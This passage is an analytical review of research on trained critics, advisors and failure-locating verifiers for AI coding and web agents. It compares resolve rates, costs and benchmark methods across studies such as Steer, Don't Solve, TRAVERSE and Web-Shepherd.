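With Qwen3-32B as the author agent, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified was 8.8% without a critic, 10.0% with the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic, 13.8% with the same critic after SFT, and 26.8% with Opus as the critic. The trained critic raised the rate by a little over a quarter as much as Opus did. The proportion was almost the same with Qwen3-Next-80B, where the trained critic added 5.2 points and Opus added 18.2.

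The table shows the percentage of issues resolved by all six author agents.

| Author agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | 4B after SFT | 4B after SFT and DPO | 8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
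| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The best trained critic improved each agent's results by 5.6 to 16.0 points, and all six gains were statistically significant. Training the 4-billion-parameter critic with SFT and DPO improved results by 4.2 to 18.0 points over its untrained base. DPO's part of that gain ranged from 0.6 points (three issues) with GLM-4.7-Flash and o3-mini to 5 points with GPT-OSS-20B.

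Some of the gain over having no critic may come from the reminder to submit. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36.0% of its runs alone, 70.4% with the untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, and 79.2% with the fully trained one. A control in which the agent gets only the reminder would have shown how much of this increase required a critic. The reminder can't explain the difference between the trained and untrained critics, since both received it. With GPT-OSS-20B, both critics brought the submission rate to about 99%, but the share of patches that edited a relevant file was 36.6% with the untrained critic and 55.0% with the trained one.

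The baselines may also be unusually low. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which compares models using the same agent program, GPT-OSS-120B resolved 33.6% of issues without a critic. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, it resolved 20.4% at baseline and 34.8% with their best critic. Gandhi and colleagues limited each of the agent's turns to 2,048 tokens, while Vals AI allowed the maximum. If the limit cut off some of the agent's work, the critic may partly have been making up for it.

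Training taught the 8-billion-parameter critic to follow the format and stopped it from making up commands with no basis in the agent's run. These appeared in 19.3% of its critiques before SFT and in none afterwards. Of the 354 errors that the untrained critic reported, 330 were failures to check the work, and its usual advice was to run a test script. In one Django case, the agent had no such script, stopped correcting its own mistakes, and submitted a corrupted file.

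The trained critic was more useful on another Django issue. The agent was using a command that inserted a duplicate method into a file each time it ran. The critic spotted the duplicates and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. Ten steps later, the agent submitted a correct patch.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested the critic on programming languages missing from its training data. In their introduction, they report gains of 2.6 to 3.6 points on seven languages. But their results table lists a gain of 2.0 points for each of two agents on 300 issues in nine languages, which would mean each agent resolved six more issues.

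### When advice does harm

The untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's resolve rate by 3.6 points, even though the agent now submitted a patch in every run. The share of patches that edited a relevant file fell from 57.4% to 46.6%. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where an untrained advisor reduced the resolve rate on coding issues from 61.2% to 52.6%.

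Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple formula for when interrupting an agent pays off. Suppose the agent fails a share $p$ of tasks on its own. If the critic rescues a share $r$ of those failures and ruins a share $d$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

$$p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

In a 50-task trial on simulated household tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time, and the critic rescued 12% of the failures and ruined 56% of the successes. That works out to a gain of 10.7 percentage points in success rate and a loss of 6.2, so the critic helped overall. With the same rates, it would have lowered the success rate by 22 points if the agent had failed only half the tasks.

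A critic can also predict failure well without being able to prevent it. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained had an AUC of 94% on new tasks. But when it intervened in MiniMax-M2.1's work on a question-answering benchmark, the success rate fell from 64.0% to at most 38.5%. The critic could only undo the agent's last action or warn that failure was likely, so one that explains the problem might do less damage.

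Gandhi and colleagues' agents failed to resolve 78–97% of issues without a critic, so a critic had few successes to turn into failures. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a critic that fixes a fifth of the failures raises the success rate by 2 percentage points, but turning just over 2% of the successes into failures cancels that gain. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before deploying a critic.

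### Advice or dictated code

The list of 12 errors comes from SWE-PRM, an earlier prompted system that Gandhi developed with other colleagues. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) cites it as evidence that proprietary models can improve coding agents by assessing their steps. SWE-PRM's prompt asks for specific instructions. *Steer, Don't Solve* added the rules against such instructions, and also tested Opus with the original prompt.

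Opus did much better without the new rules. The resolve rate rose from 26.8% to 40.6% with Qwen3-32B as the author agent, and from 38.2% to 48.0% with Qwen3-Next-80B. To see why, "Steer, Don't Solve" examined 50 issues. With detailed advice, the agents resolved 32 of them, and in 23 cases they had copied more than 30% of the lines in the final patch from the critic. With high-level advice, they resolved 22 and copied that much in one case.

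In one of the copied cases, Opus wrote a corrected Django function and the agent reproduced it exactly, which resolved the issue. In another, from the documentation tool Sphinx, Opus suggested either changing the existing code or adding a new class. The agent chose the class and wrote 46 lines around it, but the official fix didn't add a class and the patch failed. Detailed advice therefore worked much like having Opus write part of the patch. A developer who only wants the issue fixed may not mind, but the result is weaker evidence of how well Opus can guide another model.

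A small critic benefits less from writing code. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter critic on Opus's detailed critiques instead of its high-level ones, the resolve rate was 12.6% rather than 13.8% with Qwen3-32B (six fewer issues) and 24.6% rather than 25.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B (three fewer). The detailed training set may also have been smaller, since the CWM runs yielded only 3,135 detailed critiques. These results are therefore weak evidence for leaving out low-level advice.

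The trained critic didn't always leave it out, either. In a SymPy case, a missing package stopped the agent from running any code. The critic told the agent to read the source instead, but also gave a file and line as the bug's location.

Asawa and colleagues let training decide how specific the advice should be. Their small advisor also steps in every five steps, but it learns by RL from how the run ends, with no teacher to imitate. An unresolved issue earns nothing, and a resolved one earns

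$$0.5+0.5\times\frac{40-\text{steps}}{40}$$

A fix in 10 steps earns a reward of 0.875, and one in 30 steps earns 0.625. "Steer, Don't Solve" trained its advisor on 56 issues from a single Python library and tested it on 49 others from the same library. With the advisor, Gemini 2.5 Flash still resolved 61.2% of the test issues, but took 14.4 steps on average instead of 19.1.

For one of these issues, the untrained advisor wrote a four-part plan with example code. After training, it told the agent to look at one property and gave it a single search command. So a small model can usefully recommend a concrete action. A bad search also wastes only a step or so, whereas a bad patch can make the whole task fail.

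The trained advisor also shortened runs by Gemini 3 Pro, which it had never advised in training, from 31.7 steps to 26.3 (17%) without affecting the resolve rate. The paper's abstract gives a 24.6% reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, but this figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### What if Opus did the work?

A developer who can use Opus for advice could also have it write the patch. Opus 4.6 resolved 78.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in Vals AI's test, at $1.22 per task. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reported 75.6% from a separate run by the benchmark's own team. Both runs used versions of the same simple agent program.

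The table compares this with Qwen3-32B and its critics. It also includes GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer and much cheaper model that Vals AI tested. The last two columns show the average value per task after subtracting cost, if each resolved issue is worth $1 or $5 to the developer.

| Arrangement | Resolved | Cost per task | Net value at $1 | Net value at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 8.8% | $0.05 | $0.04 | $0.39 |
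| With the trained 8B critic | 13.8% | $0.04 | $0.10 | $0.65 |
| With Opus, high-level advice | 26.8% | $0.27 | $0.00 | $1.07 |
| With Opus, detailed advice | 40.6% | $0.34 | $0.07 | $1.69 |
| Opus 4.6 alone | 78.2% | $1.22 | −$0.44 | $2.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone | 93.0% | $0.04 | $0.89 | $4.61 |

The trained critic lowered the total cost because the agent needed fewer steps. Replacing it with Opus giving high-level advice costs about $0.23 more per task and resolves 13 more issues per 100, or about $1.75 per additional issue. (Gandhi and colleagues' methodology section gives the cost with Opus as $0.28 per task instead of $0.267, which would raise the cost per additional issue to $1.85.) With detailed advice, each additional issue costs about $1.10.

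Having Opus do all the work costs about $1.83 per additional issue resolved compared with the trained critic. Having it give high-level advice costs nearly as much per additional issue and resolves far fewer. Compared with having Opus give detailed advice, having it do all the work costs about $2.35 per additional issue. Opus working alone is therefore the best of the first five arrangements if a resolved issue is worth more than about $2.35, as it would be to nearly all developers.

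GPT-5.6 Luna is an even clearer choice, because it resolves almost seven times as many issues as Qwen3-32B with its trained critic, at about the same cost. The tests had different settings, and newer models may have seen some of the fixes during training because the issues are public. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so high. But even if Luna did much worse on a developer's own issues, it would probably still beat Qwen3-32B and its critic.

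### When training pays for itself

The table leaves out the cost of training. Gandhi and colleagues don't report it, but the charges for Opus suggest about $0.05–0.10 per critique, so the roughly 9,000 critiques for SFT would have cost about $450–900. The developer also has to pay for DPO data, computing time, testing and labor, which is probably the largest cost.

Upkeep adds to the cost. The $0.04 per task is based on what hosting companies charge for the public version of Qwen3-8B, but a developer with a custom critic may have to rent a server to run it. If the server costs $500 a month and handles 5,000 tasks in that time, it alone would add $0.10 per task.

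Let $K$ be the one-off cost of training and $U$ the total cost of upkeep while the critic is in use. The trained critic costs $c_T$ per task and gives a resolve rate of $p_T$, while the alternative costs $c_A$ and gives $p_A$. If a resolved issue is worth $v$, training pays for itself after $n$ tasks, where

$$n=\frac{K+U}{(c_A-c_T)-v\,(p_A-p_T)}$$

The first term in the denominator is what the critic saves on each task, and the second is the value of the issues that only the alternative would have resolved. If the denominator is zero or negative, training never pays for itself.

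Suppose training and upkeep together cost $8,000 (an invented figure) and a resolved issue is worth $1. The trained critic then pays for itself after about 133,000 tasks compared with no critic, about 82,000 compared with Opus giving high-level advice, and about 276,000 compared with Opus giving detailed advice. The last figure is the relevant one because detailed advice from Opus is the best of those three alternatives when a resolved issue is worth $1. It is also sensitive to rounding, since the trained critic's advantage is only about $0.03 per task. Compared with GPT-5.6 Luna, the trained critic never pays for itself.

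The rule favours training when the developer has a very large number of low-value tasks and can't replace the author agent, for example because the code must stay on a private server. The critic also has to stay in use long enough to break even. At 5,000 tasks a month, 276,000 tasks would take more than four and a half years, and by then the developer would almost certainly have replaced the author agent.

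### Advising stronger agents

A small advisor can help a much stronger agent if it has learned something the agent hasn't. Asawa and colleagues trained one to advise GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations, and using it with GPT-5.2 raised accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On ordinary mathematics problems, an advisor trained the same way did not significantly help GPT-4o mini, probably because it had learned nothing that GPT-4o mini hadn't.

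In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to advise a financial research agent built by his company, Samaya AI. The model gives its advice once, before the agent starts work. To train it, he ran the agent on training questions using several strategies and recorded which got the best grades. A larger model, given those grades, wrote the advice that would have helped, and the small model learned to write such advice from the question alone.

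On a benchmark of 220 questions, the trained advisor raised the agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent reached 56.0% on its own at its high-effort setting, so the advisor's main benefit was that it cost 37% less per question than high effort. For many developers, spending more on the same agent is a more realistic alternative to using an advisor than replacing the agent would be.

A prompted frontier advisor can also cost less if the agent consults it only when needed. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a feature that lets its smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, ask Opus for a short plan or correction. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 with advice from Opus 4.6 resolved 2.7 percentage points more of the issues in a multilingual coding benchmark than Sonnet alone, at 11.9% lower cost. However, Sonnet used its thinking mode only when working alone, so some of the saving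 could come from turning that mode off.

Agents aren't good at knowing when to ask for advice. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as its advisor on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent system decided when to consult the advisor, it averaged only 0.41 consultations per issue, usually late in the run. The researchers instead trained a simple controller, ARIA, to decide based on how far the run has progressed, whether the latest output shows an error and whether the agent has already had advice. ARIA learns from the outcomes of other tasks, with a small penalty for each consultation.

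| Arrangement | Resolved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| Advice at every opportunity, up to 4 times | 34.0% | $21.39 |
| Advice when ARIA chooses, up to 4 times | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| Advice at every opportunity, up to 10 times | 54.7% | $27.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 62.0% | $45.90 |

ARIA and the random schedule used similar numbers of consultations, so the 20-point difference comes mainly from timing. More than half of ARIA's consultations came just before the agent submitted its work. A critic that steps in every 5 or 10 steps, like Gandhi and colleagues', may therefore give much of its advice when it does little good. Frequent advice can still work, though. Allowing up to ten consultations led to more resolved issues than ARIA did, at about 26% higher cost.

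Better timing didn't make the agent follow the advice. A language model classified the main problem in 58% of ARIA's remaining failures as the agent ignoring relevant advice, and people checked a sample of its classifications. Gandhi and colleagues describe a similar case in which their trained critic intervened 13 times on one Django issue. The critic kept telling the agent that it was stuck viewing the same code, and the agent stopped acting on the advice.

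## TRAVERSE: training a small model to find where a long run went wrong

Gandhi and colleagues' critic comments on an agent's current problems, but those problems may have started many steps earlier. If an agent misreads a setting at step 7 and its tests fail at step 30, advice about the tests may not help much. A reviewer that could point to step 7 would show the agent what to undo and the developer what to fix.

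In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built TRAVERSE, a benchmark for finding where a long run went wrong, and trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier, to do this. They conclude that locating failure is "a learnable skill that frontier scale lacks".

### What counts as the first mistake

Each step of a run consists of the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. Annotators marked a step as a mistake if it met three conditions:

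1. The agent committed to something that changes the state of the work, and didn't just read a file or a log.
2. The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point.
3. It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

The reviewer has to name the earliest such step, or answer −1 if there is none. TRAVERSE contains 1,423 runs with 44,341 steps.

| Source of tasks | Runs with a mistake | Runs without | Average steps, runs with a mistake | Median position of first mistake |
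|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software issues) | 306 | 294 | 27.8 | 14 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 541 | 180 | 34.8 | 7 |
| BixBench (biological data analysis) | 38 | 64 | 11.7 | 2.5 |

The software and terminal runs came from two existing collections, *TRAIL* and one that Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built in *CodeTracer*. The agents in these runs used five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Rahman and colleagues produced the science runs themselves with eight Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The benchmark contains 600 SWE-bench runs, although they say they selected it from a corpus with only 565.

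Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step the first mistake was in. The annotators therefore probably disagreed about the step in at least a fifth of runs, so we shouldn't expect even an excellent reviewer to score close to 100%.

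Rahman and colleagues call the runs with a mistake "failed", but in 343 of the corpus's 2,518 runs the agent made a mistake, recovered and solved the task. In another 588 runs, the agent failed without any single mistake that the annotators could identify. These 588 runs make up 43% of all runs that didn't solve the task, and a reviewer that looks for a first mistake has nothing to find in them.

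### How Scout learned

Scout started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. The training data had a label for every step, and about 9% of the steps were mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash received each run with the step labels and wrote an analysis explaining why each step was right or wrong. If its verdicts didn't match the labels exactly, it tried again. Scout learned to reproduce these analyses for 1,904 runs without seeing the labels. As with other critics trained this way, nothing checked whether the explanations were true.

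In the RL stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run and received the reward

$$r=0.7\,R_{\text{step}}+0.3\,V$$

where $V$ is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains any mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a run with mistakes, $R_{\text{step}}$ is Scout's recall on correct steps multiplied by its recall on incorrect ones. For a run without mistakes, it is 1 if Scout marks every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

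Multiplying the two recalls matters because most steps are correct. A verifier that approved every step would score 0 with the product, but 0.5 with the average, which is balanced accuracy. The term $V$ gives the model a learning signal before it can find the right steps.

Suppose an agent has to report a company's total sales in euros (an invented example).

| Step | What the agent does | Label |
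|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | Correct |
| 2 | Reads the header of the sales file, which says that amounts are in cents | Correct |
| 3 | Writes a script that adds up the amounts as if they were euros | Mistake |
| 4 | Runs the script, which prints 1,250,000 | Correct |
| 5 | Writes "€1,250,000" in the report | Mistake |
| 6 | Opens the report to check that it was saved | Correct |

The right answer is step 3, because the agent had already read that the amounts were in cents. The benchmark counts exact matches and also reports how often a reviewer comes within one or three steps of the right answer. Here is how it would score six possible analyses, with the reward each would earn in training.

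| Steps marked as mistakes | First mistake named | Benchmark result | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | Exact | 1.00 |
| 3 only | 3 | Exact | 0.65 |
| 5 only | 5 | Two steps late | 0.65 |
| 4 only | 4 | One step late | 0.30 |
| All six | 1 | Two steps early | 0.30 |
| None | None | Missed | 0 |

An analysis that finds only the later mistake gets the same reward as one that finds only the first. The reward therefore trains Scout to recognise wrong steps in general, with no extra credit for finding the one the benchmark tests for.

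### Six frontier models on the same task

Rahman and colleagues tested six prompted models on the full benchmark. The table shows how often each model identified the exact step of the mistake in runs that had one, and how often it came within three steps on SWE-bench.

| Model | SWE-bench | SWE-bench, within three steps | Terminal-Bench | BixBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
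| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Every model found the exact step in less than a third of the software runs and less than a third of the terminal runs. Opus 4.6 did worst on SWE-bench, largely because it reported a mistake in only 31.7% of the runs that had one. When it did report one, it named the right step about 23% of the time, close to GPT-5.5's 27%.

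Rahman and colleagues compared Scout with frontier models on 258 runs kept out of its training, 133 of which had a mistake. They report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately, but their results tables don't give Scout's accuracy, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. With 133 runs, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

The comparison also says little about scale. All six prompted models are large, and the evaluation plan doesn't include Scout's untrained base.

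### Labels the prompt doesn't explain

The frontier models received the whole run in one prompt, with a short definition of an error and no worked examples. Rahman and colleagues don't say how much reasoning they allowed these models. Scout was trained on 1,904 labelled runs from the same corpus as the test runs, so it could have learned the annotators' habits as well as the general skill of finding errors.

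Those habits matter because the prompt and the labels use different definitions of an error. Under the prompt's definition, an error must contribute directly to a wrong outcome or prevent a correct solution. But the annotators also marked mistakes that the agent recovered from, and in the corpus agents solved 72% of the software tasks in which they had made a mistake. If the benchmark has a similar mix, a model that followed the prompt literally would answer −1 for most software runs that contain a mistake.

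Opus 4.6's results fit this explanation. It flagged few of the SWE-bench runs that contained a mistake, but 92.2% of such runs from Terminal-Bench, where agents recovered only 19% of the time. Comparing its answers on solved and unsolved runs would show whether it was missing the mistakes or applying the definition it was given.

The conflict also affects runs in which annotators marked no mistake. The published percentages imply that 14 of the 64 such BixBench runs ended in a wrong answer. If a prompted model blamed a step in one of those 14 runs, its answer would count as a false alarm. A model trained on such labels, however, could learn when annotators tend to leave a failed run unmarked.

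Some labels may also depend on hindsight. Li and colleagues labelled the runs in their collection using the reference solution, working back from the failing test to the earliest decision that led to it. Their rule was to mark ambiguous steps as incorrect. Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised these labels, but any remaining traces of the original method would favour a model trained on the labels. A fair comparison would give the prompted baseline the full labelling rules and some labelled runs as examples.

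### Prompted models with a better procedure

Li and colleagues showed how much the procedure matters on runs like those in TRAVERSE. Their tool, CodeTracer, organises a run as a tree that separates steps that change something from steps that only gather information. The model uses short summaries to find suspicious parts of the tree, then opens individual steps to check them. The tool raised GPT-5's F1 score for finding the faulty steps from 18.8% to 48.0% and roughly halved the tokens it used. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by similar amounts, and none of the models needed further training. The tool's designers also wrote the labels, which may have raised the scores.

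*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger difference on the SWE-bench runs in *TRAIL*. When GPT-5.4 read a whole run at once, 7% of the steps it flagged matched a labelled error, compared with 86% when it judged each step separately. This measure ignores errors that the model misses, and the researchers work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools. Even so, a lack of ability is unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's poor score.

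Reading a run as a whole can mislead a reviewer because the consequences of a mistake are often easier to see than the mistake itself. A plausible but wrong instruction to a tool may lead to error messages and retries, and the reviewer then blames a retry. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. Its method, SOAP, gives each step a suspicion score based on a model's internal representation of that step. It then raises the scores of earlier steps that the model attended to when reading suspicious later ones.

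SOAP was compared with prompted and trained methods, all using Qwen3.5-9B, on five sets of failed runs. StepFinder, a classifier trained on runs with artificially inserted errors, identified the step where the run went wrong in 7–30% of cases, depending on the set. ErrorProbe, which prompts the model to propose a diagnosis and then verify it, was right in 20–55% and beat StepFinder on every set. SOAP did best on all five, with 23–62%. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it needs some labelled runs to choose its settings.

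An earlier comparison of trained and prompted locators had a similar result. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that named the responsible agent and step better than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did in runs where several agents worked together. The model was trained with RL on about 2,500 failed runs with step labels, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). *FALAT* (2026) reports that prompted models with a structured search beat AgenTracer's model by 8.7 points on one set of such runs and 5.2 on another. Size helped somewhat in those tests, since small models prompted without the search were almost never right. But even Claude Sonnet 4, the best model prompted without the search, found the right step in only 38.8% of the runs in one set and 18.9% in the other.

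Training can also take fewer resources. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called OAT on 100 successful runs, with no labelled mistakes. It looks for steps that depart from the usual pattern of success and runs 200 to 5,000 times as fast as the prompted methods they tested. OAT was also more accurate than those methods in their tests, but in Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' tests with Qwen3.5-9B, it beat ErrorProbe on only one of the five sets.

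Training can therefore improve a small model at this task, as *AgenTracer* had already shown. The other half of Rahman and colleagues' claim is much weaker. Large models do poorly at finding the first mistake from a single prompt, but several do far better with a procedure that makes them examine steps individually. No one seems to have compared Scout with a frontier model using such a procedure.

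### From coding to biology

Scout had no training on BixBench, whose tasks involve analysing real biological data. Rahman and colleagues say that it could still locate failures there, but again their tables don't report its accuracy. The test is also small, with 38 runs that contain a mistake, so each run counts for 2.6 percentage points. GPT-5.5 got 24 right, or 63.2%.

The science runs were much easier than the others for the prompted models, probably because they were so short. Half of the first mistakes came within the first few steps. Annotators could also see suggestions from language models while labelling these runs. They were told to check every step themselves, but the suggestions may have biased some labels towards the answers a language model would give.

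The only quantified transfer result comes from best-of-N selection on BixBench. An agent attempted each task 16 times, and using Scout to choose among the attempts raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%. This suggests that Scout learned something useful beyond its training tasks. But its training data included terminal tasks in data science and scientific computing, so the subject wasn't entirely new, and the gain was modest for 16 times as many attempts.

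### Did finding the fault improve the work?

The evidence that Scout helps coding agents also comes from best-of-N selection. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout chose among five attempts per task by Claude Opus 4.6 and raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. Choosing among the same attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% and Gemini 3 Flash 80.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 75.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

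There was a stronger prompted baseline than these. The attempts came from Kwok and colleagues, whose own prompted method had reached 86.4% on Terminal-Bench, three or four of the 89 tasks behind Scout. On SWE-bench Verified, their method reached 78.2%, slightly more than Scout, probably on the same attempts. ForgeCode made the Terminal-Bench attempts, so the doubts about its leaderboard runs apply here too.

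Scout's training runs also came from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, so it may have been trained on labelled attempts by other agents at the same tasks for which it later chose the best attempt. BixBench doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller than on Terminal-Bench.

More importantly, the pipeline ranks attempts by the probability Scout gives to the whole run being correct, as other verifiers do, and doesn't use the location of the mistake. Learning to label steps may have made that probability more accurate, but showing this would require a comparison with a version of Scout trained only on whole-run outcomes.

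Li and colleagues tested more directly whether it helps to know where a run went wrong. They took failed runs, gave the same model CodeTracer's diagnosis as a hint and let it try again with the original budget. The success rate rose for every model they tested. The diagnosis took another 5,000 to 8,000 tokens, which they didn't count towards the budget. The best evidence that locating a fault helps an agent fix it therefore comes from prompted models.

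An agent may need to know more than that it has gone wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' corpus, software agents that noticed their first mistake solved the task 76% of the time, the same as those that didn't. Among terminal agents, 18% of those that noticed solved the task, compared with 16% of those that didn't. This doesn't prove that noticing is useless, because agents may mostly notice the mistakes that are hardest to undo. A hint on a fresh attempt, as in Li and colleagues' test, lets the agent avoid the mistake without first having to repair the damage.

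## Web-Shepherd and other trained judges of web agents

Li and colleagues' agents could use the diagnosis of a failed run because they could start the task again, which a web agent often can't do. Kim, Chae and colleagues point out in *Web-Shepherd* (2025) that if an agent makes eight attempts to book a flight, the user can't choose the best one and return the other tickets. A judge of web agents is therefore most useful if it can flag a wrong action before the agent takes it.

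### What a judge has to check

Web tasks rarely come with tests. A developer can write a rule that checks the final page or the agent's answer, but each task needs its own rule, and the rule can break when the website changes. Success also depends on the state of the page, such as which filters are on and what is in the cart. This state appears in screenshots or in the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements.

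One task in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) asks the agent to buy the cheapest cereal in an online shop's Cereals category that has a character on the box. A judge would have to check at least five things:

| Requirement | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The product is in the Cereals category | Category or product page |
| The box shows a character | Product photo |
| No cheaper cereal has a character on its box | Photos and prices of all the cheaper cereals |
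| The agent placed the order | Confirmation page |
| The order contains nothing else | Cart or confirmation page |

The agent found a suitable box of Cocoa Puffs, put it in the cart and stopped without buying it. The judge, a prompted GPT-4o, approved the run and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

On a desktop, the evidence a judge needs may not be on the screen. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 321 desktop runs. A judge can typically assess only 40 of them from what is visible. For the rest, it must open a file the agent produced or look up a hidden setting.

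### Web-Shepherd: scoring each action against a checklist

Kim and colleagues trained Web-Shepherd to score an agent's next action before the agent takes it. After three hours of training, annotators wrote tasks for 50 real websites and then carried them out. The researchers discarded 15% of this work, which left 851 tasks. GPT-4o turned each human run into a checklist of subgoals broad enough to be reached in different ways. For example, it combined two separate filtering steps into one item.

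To get examples of bad actions, the researchers had several models propose a next step at each point in the human runs. They kept proposals that differed from the human's action, and used rules to remove those that did the same thing in another way, such as clicking on a search box before typing in it. This gave them 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 human ones. Some of the rejected actions may still have been reasonable, since the rules can't cover every valid alternative.

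Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist for the task. For each proposed action, it then writes feedback and marks each item as "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". It learned to write the feedback and judgments through SFT. To score an action, the pipeline uses the probabilities of the labels:

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of items. It averages this over five sampled reviews. Suppose the agent has just opened the Cereals category and is considering two actions (the probabilities are invented).

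| Checklist item | Sort by price: Yes / In Progress | Add the first cereal to the cart: Yes / In Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Open the Cereals category | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Find the cheapest cereal with a character | 10% / 80% | 10% / 10% |
| Add it to the cart | 0% / 0% | 10% / 10% |
| Place the order | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Score | 0.375 | 0.325 |

Sorting wins because it makes progress on the second item, even though it doesn't complete anything.

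The researchers also trained a version that learned only to score the human's action above the rejected ones. It did worse, especially on unfamiliar websites, and seemed to make little use of the checklist. Training Web-Shepherd took only about 16 GPU-hours.

### How much better than prompting?

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which the judge picks the human's action from five candidates, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows results in percent on Mind2Web tasks from websites outside that dataset's training set, and on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Every judge received a reference checklist and a text version of the page.

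| Judge | Steps right, Mind2Web | Steps right, WebArena | Tasks with every step right, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 39.1 | 15.0 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 52.0 | 53.6 | 15.0 |
| Prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.5 | 37.7 | 5.0 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 79.7 | 85.5 | 60.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 80.4 | 95.7 | 85.0 |

The last column covers only 20 tasks, so 85% is 17 tasks and 15% is three. The paper's introduction compares the 85% with GPT-4o-mini's score without a checklist, which is 5%.

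Even so, the lead on individual steps is very large, and it held on new websites. Part of it may come from the test's wrong answers. The researchers collected these much as they had for training, by filtering models' proposals with the same rules, so Web-Shepherd had been trained to tell human actions from model-written ones. GPT-4o-mini also wrote some of the wrong answers, which probably made it rate them as more plausible when it was the judge. The main results don't include Web-Shepherd's untrained base models.

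The tests with live agents avoid these problems. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and took the one with the highest score. These are the percentages of 165 WebArena tasks completed:

| Judge | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| Prompted GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 26.7 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 32.1 | 37.0 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.6 | 39.4 |

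With the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd as its judge, GPT-4o-mini completed more tasks than GPT-4o did alone. The gain was 10.9 points over having no judge and 10.3 points over using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, though the paper's abstract gives 10.9 for the second comparison. The test included no other prompted judge, so it doesn't show whether a stronger one would have matched Web-Shepherd.

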